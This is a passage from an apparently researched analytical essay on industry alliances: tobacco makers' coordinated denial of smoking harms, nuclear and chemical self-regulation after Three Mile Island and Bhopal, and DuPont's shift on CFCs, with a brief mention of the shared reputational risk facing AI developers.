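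Some executives may have believed what they signed. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that in 1953 many officials expected further research to disprove the link between smoking and cancer. But that same year Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the scientific literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm it. Trial evidence summarised by the D.C. Circuit indicates that the manufacturers became more certain of the danger as they did more of their own research, but didn't change their public position.

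### Science, publicity and campaigning

Publicised science triggered this alliance more than an organised risk campaign did. The executives at the Plaza were worried about studies and about what smokers were reading. Kessler (2006), the trial judge in the federal lawsuit *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, likewise found that the companies had recognised by 1953 that they needed to act together against accumulating evidence. The founding of the alliance therefore shows that an industry can form a strong defensive alliance without much campaigning, but it cannot show that campaigners unite their targets.

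The case is still relevant to campaigns. The first four studies appeared in medical journals in 1950, but the companies formed their committee only after the press had spent several years spreading the findings. The Frank Statement opened with a complaint about the "wide publicity" that the mouse experiments had received. Campaigners try to create the same kind of public fear, so a campaign that frightened as many customers might have had a similar effect. The timing doesn't show whether publicity or evidence prompted the companies to act, because the evidence grew stronger as the publicity grew, and the mouse study came out in the same month as the meeting.

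Organised opposition to smoking grew after the cigarette makers had formed their alliance. Harris mentions anti-smoking campaigns on prime-time television in the late 1960s, when the alliance was more than a decade old. The tobacco case is therefore better evidence of what keeps an alliance together under pressure than of whether campaigners cause one to form.

### What held the alliance together

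Harris explains the alliance with an example of four firms that all sell an inferior product and save money as long as none of them develops a better one. Each is tempted to overtake the others, so the firms need some way to detect and punish any firm that cheats.

Several features of the cigarette industry made cooperation easier. It had few sellers, and as late as 1982 the four largest held 87% of the American market. The stakes also discouraged firms from racing to develop a superior product. In Harris's model, if the first to succeed might take the whole market and nobody knows which firm that will be, all of them may prefer that nobody tries. Cigarette companies could also agree on what to say about cancer while still competing for shelf space and smokers.

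Harris also explains why the cigarette companies needed a meeting and a committee. Firms in a stable market can sometimes cooperate without talking, because each can guess how the others will react. New studies, new products and possible regulation make those reactions much harder to guess, and joint research requires an explicit agreement about who will pay.

The companies had no safe cigarette to switch to. Internal documents show that by the late 1960s and early 1970s they knew that low-tar brands, which seemed safer, were unlikely to be healthier. Smokers who craved nicotine took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they took in more tar than advertised. In 1978 a scientist at Lorillard acknowledged that smoking could never be safe. If a company had admitted the harm, the admission would have applied to nearly everything it sold.

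Such an admission would also have put the company's competitors in legal danger. They all sold much the same product, so a smoker's lawyers could have used one company's admission in a case against any of the others. The shared denial therefore depended on the company most likely to break it, as in the weakest-point game. The longer the denial lasted, the more each company would have had to explain if it changed its position.

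The companies defended themselves through shared institutions. Their executives filled the boards of the research committee and the Tobacco Institute, their trade association. According to the D.C. Circuit, these bodies trained company representatives in the common message and paid for projects meant to produce favourable research and trial witnesses. Kessler's opinion covers a Committee of Counsel at the Tobacco Institute, joint research directed by executives and lawyers, and special accounts that lawyers used. These arrangements probably made it harder for a company to leave the group, since opening its files would also expose what it had done with the others.

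The alliance also expanded to new countries and issues. According to SourceWatch's *December, 1976 "Memorandum to File" by Hugh Cullman*, the head of Britain's Imperial Tobacco proposed a meeting in 1976 where companies from several countries would plan a common defence. The following year, companies founded an International Committee on Smoking Issues. When secondhand smoke became a concern, American manufacturers created the Center for Indoor Air Research to coordinate and fund research that would appear independent.

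### The alleged agreement on research and health claims

The 1953 planning memo is good evidence that the companies promised not to compete over health. The record is less clear on how long they kept the promise and whether they also agreed not to test their own cigarettes on animals. SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement* collects company documents that bear on the second question. In a 1968 memo, Philip Morris's research director, Helmut Wakeham, wrote that some major companies were expanding their biological studies "in spite of previous arrangements within the tobacco industry". William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, testified in 2002 that colleagues and superiors had told him of an agreement not to do in-house biological research on cigarettes as sold.

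The same documents suggest that companies broke the agreement. Wakeham reported that American Tobacco had moved its research in great secrecy from a medical college to its own laboratory. According to SourceWatch, British American Tobacco opted out in 1976 so that it could market low-tar products better. In 1981 Frank Colby of R.J. Reynolds reported that Philip Morris had kept animal laboratories in the United States for at least three or four years, contrary to what he called the "alleged" agreement. Farone's testimony is second-hand. SourceWatch is a wiki, and an anti-smoking foundation paid for its tobacco pages, but its quotations come from named documents.

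Harris argues that cheating is compatible with collusion, and that the test is whether the other firms detect the cheating and stop it. That is reasonable, but without evidence of punishment, this argument would make the theory almost impossible to disprove. Colby's report shows detection, since he noted that he had passed the information to everyone concerned, but he also reported that the laboratories were still operating.

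The companies' promise about health claims seems to have held less well than their shared denial of harm. Companies sold filters and low-tar brands to worried smokers, and the D.C. Circuit described evidence that they promoted low-tar cigarettes as less harmful. They could do this without conceding that any cigarette caused cancer. The trial court found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back workable designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The evidence for an alliance to deny harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an effective ban on developing safer products.

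### Liggett's defection and the settlements

Liggett missed the Plaza meeting but later joined the alliance. In a 1958 document, the company complained that constantly repeating "not proven" despite mounting evidence had "thoroughly discredited" the research committee. It still stayed in the alliance for almost four more decades.

In 1996 Liggett left the cigarette makers' alliance and settled with several US states that were suing the industry over the cost of treating smokers. According to the D.C. Circuit, Liggett eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. It also restricted its advertising, put disclosures on its packets and cooperated with state and federal lawyers in their cases against the other companies.

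Liggett had less to lose than its competitors because it sold mainly discount cigarettes and did little traditional consumer advertising. Harris's general analysis predicts that the firm that gains most from collusion has the least reason to cheat, and that small participants are more likely to do so. The states also offered Liggett relief from claims that a small company might not survive. Public criticism could not provide this kind of outside reward, which can make it worthwhile to leave an expensive joint defence.

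The shared denial broke down gradually. In 1998 Philip Morris's chairman said he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking. The next year the company acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer, but in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission in February 2000 it insisted that this was not an admission. Liggett's departure hurt the industry's legal position sooner, because Liggett was now helping the states.

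In 1998 the major manufacturers and 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement; the other four states had already settled separately. The agreement required the companies to disband the Council for Tobacco Research (the research committee's name since 1964), the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The companies thus gave up their main joint bodies in the United States, but they settled together. In Harris's view, only the long-term conduct of the whole industry can prove that an alliance has ended, so neither Liggett's exit nor the closure of these bodies would be enough alone.

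Philip Morris later split from its rivals over regulation. During the 2000s it supported giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco, while Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, which Congress passed in 2009. Rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris, the market leader. The company may also have wanted predictable rules and a better reputation, so its support does not necessarily mean that campaigners had persuaded it. The companies sometimes wanted similar things even when they acted separately. The FDA commissioned *Clearing the Smoke*, a report on products that might reduce the harm from tobacco, from the Institute of Medicine. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of internal documents, found that the companies organised individually to influence the committee that wrote the report, and that they were satisfied with the result.

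### Whether campaigners, lawsuits or whistleblowers broke it

Public criticism alone did not break the alliance. By 1958 the American Cancer Society was accusing the research committee of existing to deny and mislead, but the companies kept denying the harm for decades. Lawsuits had not broken the alliance by 1972 either. That year Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, wrote that casting doubt on the health charge without denying it had worked well in court and in politics, though he thought the strategy was failing with the public.

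By the mid-1990s, opponents of the cigarette companies also had the companies' internal documents. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* credits both whistleblowers and litigation with exposing them. Congressman Henry Waxman released the two Hill & Knowlton memos from 1953. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes the first published research on internal documents, in 1995, as the start of a fundamental change in tobacco control. A 1989 strategic plan for a large British company showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective. The companies had promoted these agreements to prevent mandatory rules and gain access to governments. Such evidence made it harder for officials to treat the industry as a partner.

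The order of events suggests that the state lawsuits were the immediate cause of Liggett's defection, and that the leaked documents made those lawsuits much more dangerous by revealing what the companies knew. The lawsuits also gave individual companies a chance to settle, which whistleblowers could not offer. Campaigners' contribution is harder to measure. They helped keep smoking a public issue, which may have made suing the industry more attractive to elected attorneys general, but scientists and the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking also changed public opinion. Without the lawsuits or the leaked documents, the alliance probably would not have broken when it did, even with the campaigns.

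### The federal ruling of 2006

In September 1999 the federal government sued the major manufacturers and two of their joint bodies under a law against racketeering. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had agreed to run, and had run, an illegal enterprise to defraud smokers. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she dated the conspiracy to the meeting at the Plaza Hotel. She found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that secondhand smoke is harmful, and that they had suppressed research to avoid liability.

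Kessler also found that seven of the manufacturing defendants were likely to commit further violations, partly because they were still making misleading statements during the trial. In her view, the Master Settlement Agreement had not solved the problem, because the companies had not fully complied with it and two of the defendants were not party to it. She imposed no order on Liggett, which had left the conspiracy and remained independent of the other companies. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling in 2009 but ordered the two joint bodies dismissed from the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

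The ruling cost the companies little money directly. An appeals court had already decided that the government could not use the racketeering law to make them give up past profits, and the Los Angeles Times article *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the outcome a largely moral victory. Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about smoking. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts that, after years of appeals, these ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

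## Chemical makers and nuclear utilities after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

The cigarette companies had no safe product to sell, so they defended themselves by agreeing on what to say. Nuclear utilities and chemical makers could also reduce the danger itself, because accidents alarmed the public most, and careful operation can prevent many of them. The utilities formed a joint safety body after Three Mile Island, and the chemical makers formed one after Bhopal. The nuclear body eventually helped get a company's top executives fired, while the chemical body expelled no one for most of its first decade.

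### Why one accident costs every firm

The firms in each industry shared a reputation, meaning that the public judged them all by the worst conduct of any one. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, attribute this to outsiders' inability to tell which plants are careful. Investors, neighbours and regulators therefore treat an accident at one plant as evidence about all similar plants. If they could tell the plants apart, the accident would mainly hurt the firm responsible. A government may also penalise a whole industry because it cannot identify the culprits. For example, American officials could not work out which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so they charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up.

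Earlier research that Barnett and King cite found the same pattern in share prices. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of its rivals fell by about 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

Firms that share a reputation may still be careless, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions while its rivals get part of the benefit. De Jaegher and Hoyer found this free-riding problem when an attack strikes at random. The temptation is weaker here because real firms usually suffer more from their own accidents than from a rival's. But each firm can gain if someone inspects its rivals and punishes the careless ones, even if it has to accept inspection itself.

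In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, expects AI developers to face this problem too, including those that already belong to a joint body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation.

### How the nuclear utilities came to inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission, which recommended strict federal standards but also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

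Before Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities had mostly kept to themselves. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO's early years, Joseph Rees reports that officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself". Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the accident as appalling. His title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said the utilities realised after the accident that an event at any American plant would affect them all: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

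The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that by 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget, which the utilities paid in proportion to the number of reactors they owned. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks analysing site data, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing the results. The inspectors watched operators in simulator exercises and looked at training, maintenance and how staff dealt with their own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim for bare compliance.

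INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant that the plant had to shut down. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain the result to the others on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with the top grade.

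The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned mutual company, covered damage and lost output at the plants. Its staff could look at INPO's ratings, and it charged highly rated sites less. No utility ever tried to leave INPO. One that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and the insurer's board would probably have discussed ending the utility's coverage.

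INPO kept its grades from the public. This probably made plant staff more candid, but outsiders still could not tell a good plant from a bad one. An accident at one plant could therefore still hurt every utility, so the good ones still had reason to put pressure on the rest.

The case that established INPO's authority also shows that its power depended partly on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections and meetings, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to close. A panel convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for reopening it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had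 not fixed the plant, but INPO's criticism made it much harder for the company's leaders to keep their jobs after the shutdown.

### What INPO did for safety

American reactors improved a great deal after INPO's founding. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports the 2010 testimony of INPO's president, Jim Ellis, to the oil spill commission. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output, and by 2010 it produced about 91%. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to an average of none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

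These figures come from the head of INPO through the industry's own news service, but nobody seems to dispute the general trend. Its cause is harder to identify because the NRC also changed its approach after the accident. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the NRC set up a task force to suggest changes to fundamental aspects of plant safety policy. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives these federal reforms part of the credit for making the industry relatively safe. INPO and the NRC were working on the same plants in the same years, and INPO inspected every site, so there were no uninspected American plants to use as a comparison.

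Utilities also had commercial reasons to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. None of the figures directly measures the risk of another meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare to count. INPO very likely helped, given how closely it examined plants and how much executives cared about its grades. But the record does not show how much safer the plants were than they would have been under the NRC alone.

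The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has sometimes criticised INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously enough. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO could be harsh with a member, but its grades are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to check how often it was.

### Responsible Care

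On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman called the leak an industry issue rather than a Carbide issue. He had an interest in spreading the blame, but executives at other companies agreed. Dave Buzzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled that companies learned from Bhopal that even the best performers in the world would suffer if another company had an accident. Insurers had become reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

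Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade association, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme as a response to declining public opinion of the industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

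The American programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and relations with local communities, but the codes set no targets for results. The pollution code asked companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so a company could in principle have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", although it could expel members.

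### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested whether gentle pressure was enough. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which American plants have had to report their emissions since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Responsible Care grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

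Members were dirtier than other firms in the same branches and improved their relative performance more slowly. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between firms, and the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test depends heavily on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence about those that belonged throughout. The results do not firmly establish that membership slowed improvement, but they provide no evidence that it speeded it up.

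The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to about the same pace. Non-members may have improved faster because Responsible Care directed critics' attention to them, an explanation King and Lenox mention. Or members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study did not measure accidents, and the programme could have prevented some without reducing routine emissions.

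### Whether accidents still hurt rivals

Barnett and King studied the same programme to see whether one company's accident still hurt the others. They examined 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other companies in a sample of 735 moved from their expected value over five days.

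Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and after Responsible Care began it was negligible. Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average.

These estimates support the idea that Bhopal made the industry's reputation more shared. They are less precise than they look, because only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal. The later decline could also reflect fading memories of the disaster. Barnett and King added the time since Bhopal to their model and found no significant effect. This counts against that explanation, but other changes after 1989 could still have contributed to the decline.

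The programme seems to have helped when the accident happened at a member company, because other firms then lost less, whether or not they were members. Barnett and King suspect that this was because members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and coordinated their response to emergencies, so investors learned less from an accident. They did not measure this communication directly.

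Taken with the emissions study, this suggests that Responsible Care did more to improve the industry's reputation than to reduce its pollution. That would still benefit the companies, and openness about chemical risks has some value to people who live near a plant. But a programme that reassures outsiders without addressing what worries them may leave campaigners worse off, because it removes some of the pressure on firms to change.

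King and Lenox's data on who joined partly explain why companies paid for a benefit that outsiders received for free. Larger firms, firms with well-known names and firms that depended heavily on chemicals joined more often, and they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. The dirtier firms may have joined to shield themselves from criticism.

### Why one body had more force than the other

INPO had to control only a few dozen utilities, which operated similar plants at fixed sites, so an engineer from one could recognise bad practice at another. The chemical industry had around 1,500 firms making products as different as industrial gases and artificial fibres. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists free-riding, adverse selection and moral hazard among the main obstacles to self-regulation. In adverse selection, poor performers join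 to hide among better ones, and in moral hazard, firms make less effort once they have joined. All three are easier to prevent when members can see what the others are doing.

Nuclear utilities also had less reason to hide things from each other, because regulation limited competition between them. A chemical company that let a rival's engineers inspect its plant for two weeks might have given away commercial secrets. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited how far members of the chemical association could penalise one another.

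Most importantly, INPO's members faced sanctions from outside INPO. The NRC could close a plant, and the insurer could raise its premiums. According to King and Lenox, Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time of their study, INPO had given the NRC its assessments of particular plants only twice, but the possibility that it would do so again made its private warnings harder to ignore.

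Responsible Care had some informal power. Leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings, and because chemical companies buy so much from each other, large ones could threaten to drop careless suppliers. But researchers have little more than anecdotes about such threats. The difference between the two bodies is therefore consistent with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, ideally imposed by well-informed outsiders. Two cases are not enough to determine which difference mattered most, since the nuclear industry had nearly every advantage at once.

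### Whether such bodies exist to forestall law

Critics have argued that Responsible Care began as an attempt to head off what Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, calls "an avalanche of regulation". This is plausible, because the original purpose of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which traced its origins to 1872, was to protect its members from harmful regulation. Even if the motive was defensive, showing that the programme prevented any law would require evidence that officials dropped a particular bill or rule because of it.

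The evidence for this is clearer in another industry. The oil spill commission recounts how American electric utilities opposed rules on coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

The charge fits INPO much less well. The presidential commission that recommended self-policing also recommended strict federal standards, and the NRC continued to inspect the plants. Ellis told the oil spill commission that INPO could not legally advocate for nuclear power. The commission thought this separation important, and it concluded that the American Petroleum Institute was unfit to police drilling safety because of its long record of lobbying against stronger rules. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, told Reuters that he wanted a body like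 INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

Defenders of self-regulation reply that it can raise standards where law is slow or absent. Governments often cannot match the salaries that industry pays experts, while INPO could. Companies also operate across borders, and King argues in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that firms "can regulate where nations cannot". Responsible Care had spread to 53 countries by 2011, but many national chemical associations did not make it a condition of membership, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private governance. An international programme may therefore be weak where the law is also weak.

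The American programme did become stricter. Barnett and King report that its leadership changed, partly because of articles suggesting that it had not reduced pollution, and that it then disciplined some members. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme required outside verification. A scheme that companies started partly to protect themselves can become more demanding, but in this case it took public criticism.

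### The accidents and the campaigns

In the nuclear case, campaigners were active well before the utilities united. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that whatever safety culture the industry had began with the protests against plants such as Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire. Activists there had to learn enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults. But the utilities still acted separately during those protests, and they founded INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. This timing strongly suggests that the accident and the presidential commission were the immediate cause. The protests may still have made the accident more threatening to the utilities by giving the public a reason to distrust them and critics ready to explain what had gone wrong.

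The effects of campaigns and disasters are harder to separate in the chemical industry. Executives named Bhopal as the reason for Responsible Care, but they did so in public and in hindsight. The disaster can explain why Canadian companies acted in 1985. It explains less well why American companies waited until 1989, although they had started some parts of the programme earlier. In the meantime, public opinion had worsened, plants had begun to report their toxic emissions, and the Exxon Valdez had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Environmental campaigns probably contributed to the public's distrust. Nash, in a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, identifies that distrust as what drove the American association to adopt its own code. But no evidence isolates the campaigns' effect from that of the disasters and the new emissions data.

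Campaigners may have had more influence on pollution than on the alliance. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. If he is right, public pressure helped reduce emissions across the industry, including at the many firms that never joined Responsible Care.

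## CFC makers and fossil fuel companies, two coalitions that broke up

Responsible Care asked chemical companies to handle their products more carefully. In the dispute over the ozone layer, environmental groups wanted some of the same companies to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics. American makers and users of CFCs formed an alliance against regulation in 1980. The alliance accepted international limits in 1986, and in 1988 its most powerful member, DuPont, promised to stop making the most damaging CFCs.

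Oil, coal and car companies formed a similar coalition over climate change in 1989. It lost many of its best-known members and closed in 2002, although organised opposition to climate policy continued without it.

### The aerosol ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects people from rays that can cause skin cancer. Because the reactions don't use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

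DuPont had the most to lose. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) reports that the company owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. With other chemical companies, it put $3 million to $5 million into academic research and asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results. It also pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign paper, says that about two weeks after the company advertised this pledge in 1975, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale".

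The producers stayed united, but some of their customers stopped using CFCs. Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced in 1975 that it would remove them from its sprays, and other big brands followed. EPA Journal's *Our Fragile Atmosphere* (1986) describes front-page stories, political cartoons and a television comedy in which a husband berated his wife for using spray cans. Switching was easy because sprays with hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper to make. Aerosols' share of American CFC consumption fell from more than half in 1974 to less than 5% by 1978, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols.

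The market had therefore largely moved away from CFC aerosols before the ban. Consumer alarm was probably the main reason, but regulation may have played a part. Oregon had already banned CFC aerosols, a dozen states had considered bills, and a federal task force had recommended restrictions if further research confirmed its assessment.

European governments refused to follow the American ban on CFCs in sprays, so European companies went on selling them for that use. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. It also left them with too many factories, and after inflation their prices hardly rose for more than a decade. The American companies had learned that a rule applying only in the United States could hurt their business.

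### An alliance against American rules

In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer by 16%, the EPA proposed to regulate CFC uses other than spray cans and eventually ban them. DuPont then helped other producers and users found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The proposed rule was the immediate trigger for the alliance, as proposed rules often were in the cases Buchanan and colleagues reviewed. Public interest had faded once CFCs disappeared from spray cans, so a public campaign was probably not the direct cause.

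The Alliance's chairman, Richard Barnett, described its original goals in EPA Journal. It wanted more research, an international solution, and no rules that would hurt American industry and help foreign competitors. It also sought changes to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution.

The threat soon receded. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, after spending about $70 million on it in the second half of the 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Its scientists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

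In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers could not yet say whether chlorine had caused it, but a hole frightened people more than a forecast of gradual ozone loss. The following spring, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFC production. EPA officials said that only an 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence and found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

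The Alliance endorsed a global limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. In a September 1986 statement, DuPont also supported an international agreement to limit emissions, although it maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger.

Falkner writes that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more coordinated change, in which DuPont worked to persuade the other members of the Alliance and waited for the Alliance to announce its new position before revealing its own. Both may be right, because the front that broke was mainly international, and the coalition in the United States changed its position without losing its leader. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough with substitutes, and they reluctantly accepted a limit only if it left room for growth. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until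 the end of the negotiations.

### DuPont's decision to stop production

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but did not accept the scientific case for cuts. Its spokeswoman said there was "no imminent hazard" (Los Angeles Times, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). The Alliance later praised the EPA's proposed rules for carrying out the cut (Los Angeles Times, *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

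In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in early March its chairman refused. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a letter to the Senate in which he said the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost between 1.7% and 3% of its ozone. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that DuPont reversed its decision three weeks after refusing the senators.

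On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out of CFCs. The company said the new findings showed the treaty was too weak, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the company's CFC business, gave the turn of the century as the target.

This time DuPont acted alone. Its vice president for external affairs argued that if DuPont delayed, another producer would announce first and get the credit. The decision worried the companies that used CFCs. They had been DuPont's political allies for years and had billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed the gases. In the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, an analyst for the carmakers' association said carmakers could live with an "orderly" phase-out that gave them time to find alternatives.

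DuPont's announcement was a defection, at least on timing. The common position against regulation broke up, but the Alliance, which had defended it, survived. Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy* describes the organisation under its present name. By 2002 the Alliance was urging the Bush administration to keep to the Montreal Protocol, according to ACHR News' *Alliance Urges Continued Support for Montreal Protocol* (2002).

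### Why the CFC makers changed course

Patent expiry is a popular but poor explanation for why DuPont gave up CFCs. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates the expiry to the 1940s, some forty years before the company's change in 1986. DuPont officials also denied that patents had influenced the decision, though their denial is weak evidence by itself.

Substitutes are a better explanation. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of common CFCs. They were also hard to make, so only a few large companies could compete. Customers could tolerate the higher prices because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner.

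But DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s, so their existence alone cannot explain why it changed course when it did. Customers would not pay more for substitutes while they could still buy cheap CFCs, so there would be no market for them without regulation. DuPont made nearly the same point in its 1986 statement, which said that neither the market nor regulators had provided incentives to develop alternatives, and that with those incentives it could introduce them in about five years.

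Fear of American rules helps explain why the companies wanted a treaty. They had already lost business to European competitors after the aerosol ban, and a treaty would bind those competitors too. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont preferred a compromise treaty to a faster phase-out under American law. Its support also depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

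New science best explains the timing of the 1988 decision. The senators' request had failed only weeks earlier, and DuPont changed its mind within a week of the panel's report. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. That may be true, but the company had been moving towards substitutes for almost two years, and its officials knew the findings would soon lead to tighter rules. The science seems to have sped up a change that the company already had commercial reasons to make.

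Public pressure mattered mostly through its effects on customers and governments. In the 1970s it helped destroy the American market for CFC sprays, which made the remaining business less profitable. In 1986 alarm about the ozone hole made new regulation more likely. But campaigners could not keep DuPont working on substitutes when the evidence appeared weaker and the government was unsympathetic. The campaign probably contributed to the phase-out, but it seems very unlikely to have achieved it without the ozone hole and a substitute that DuPont could sell.

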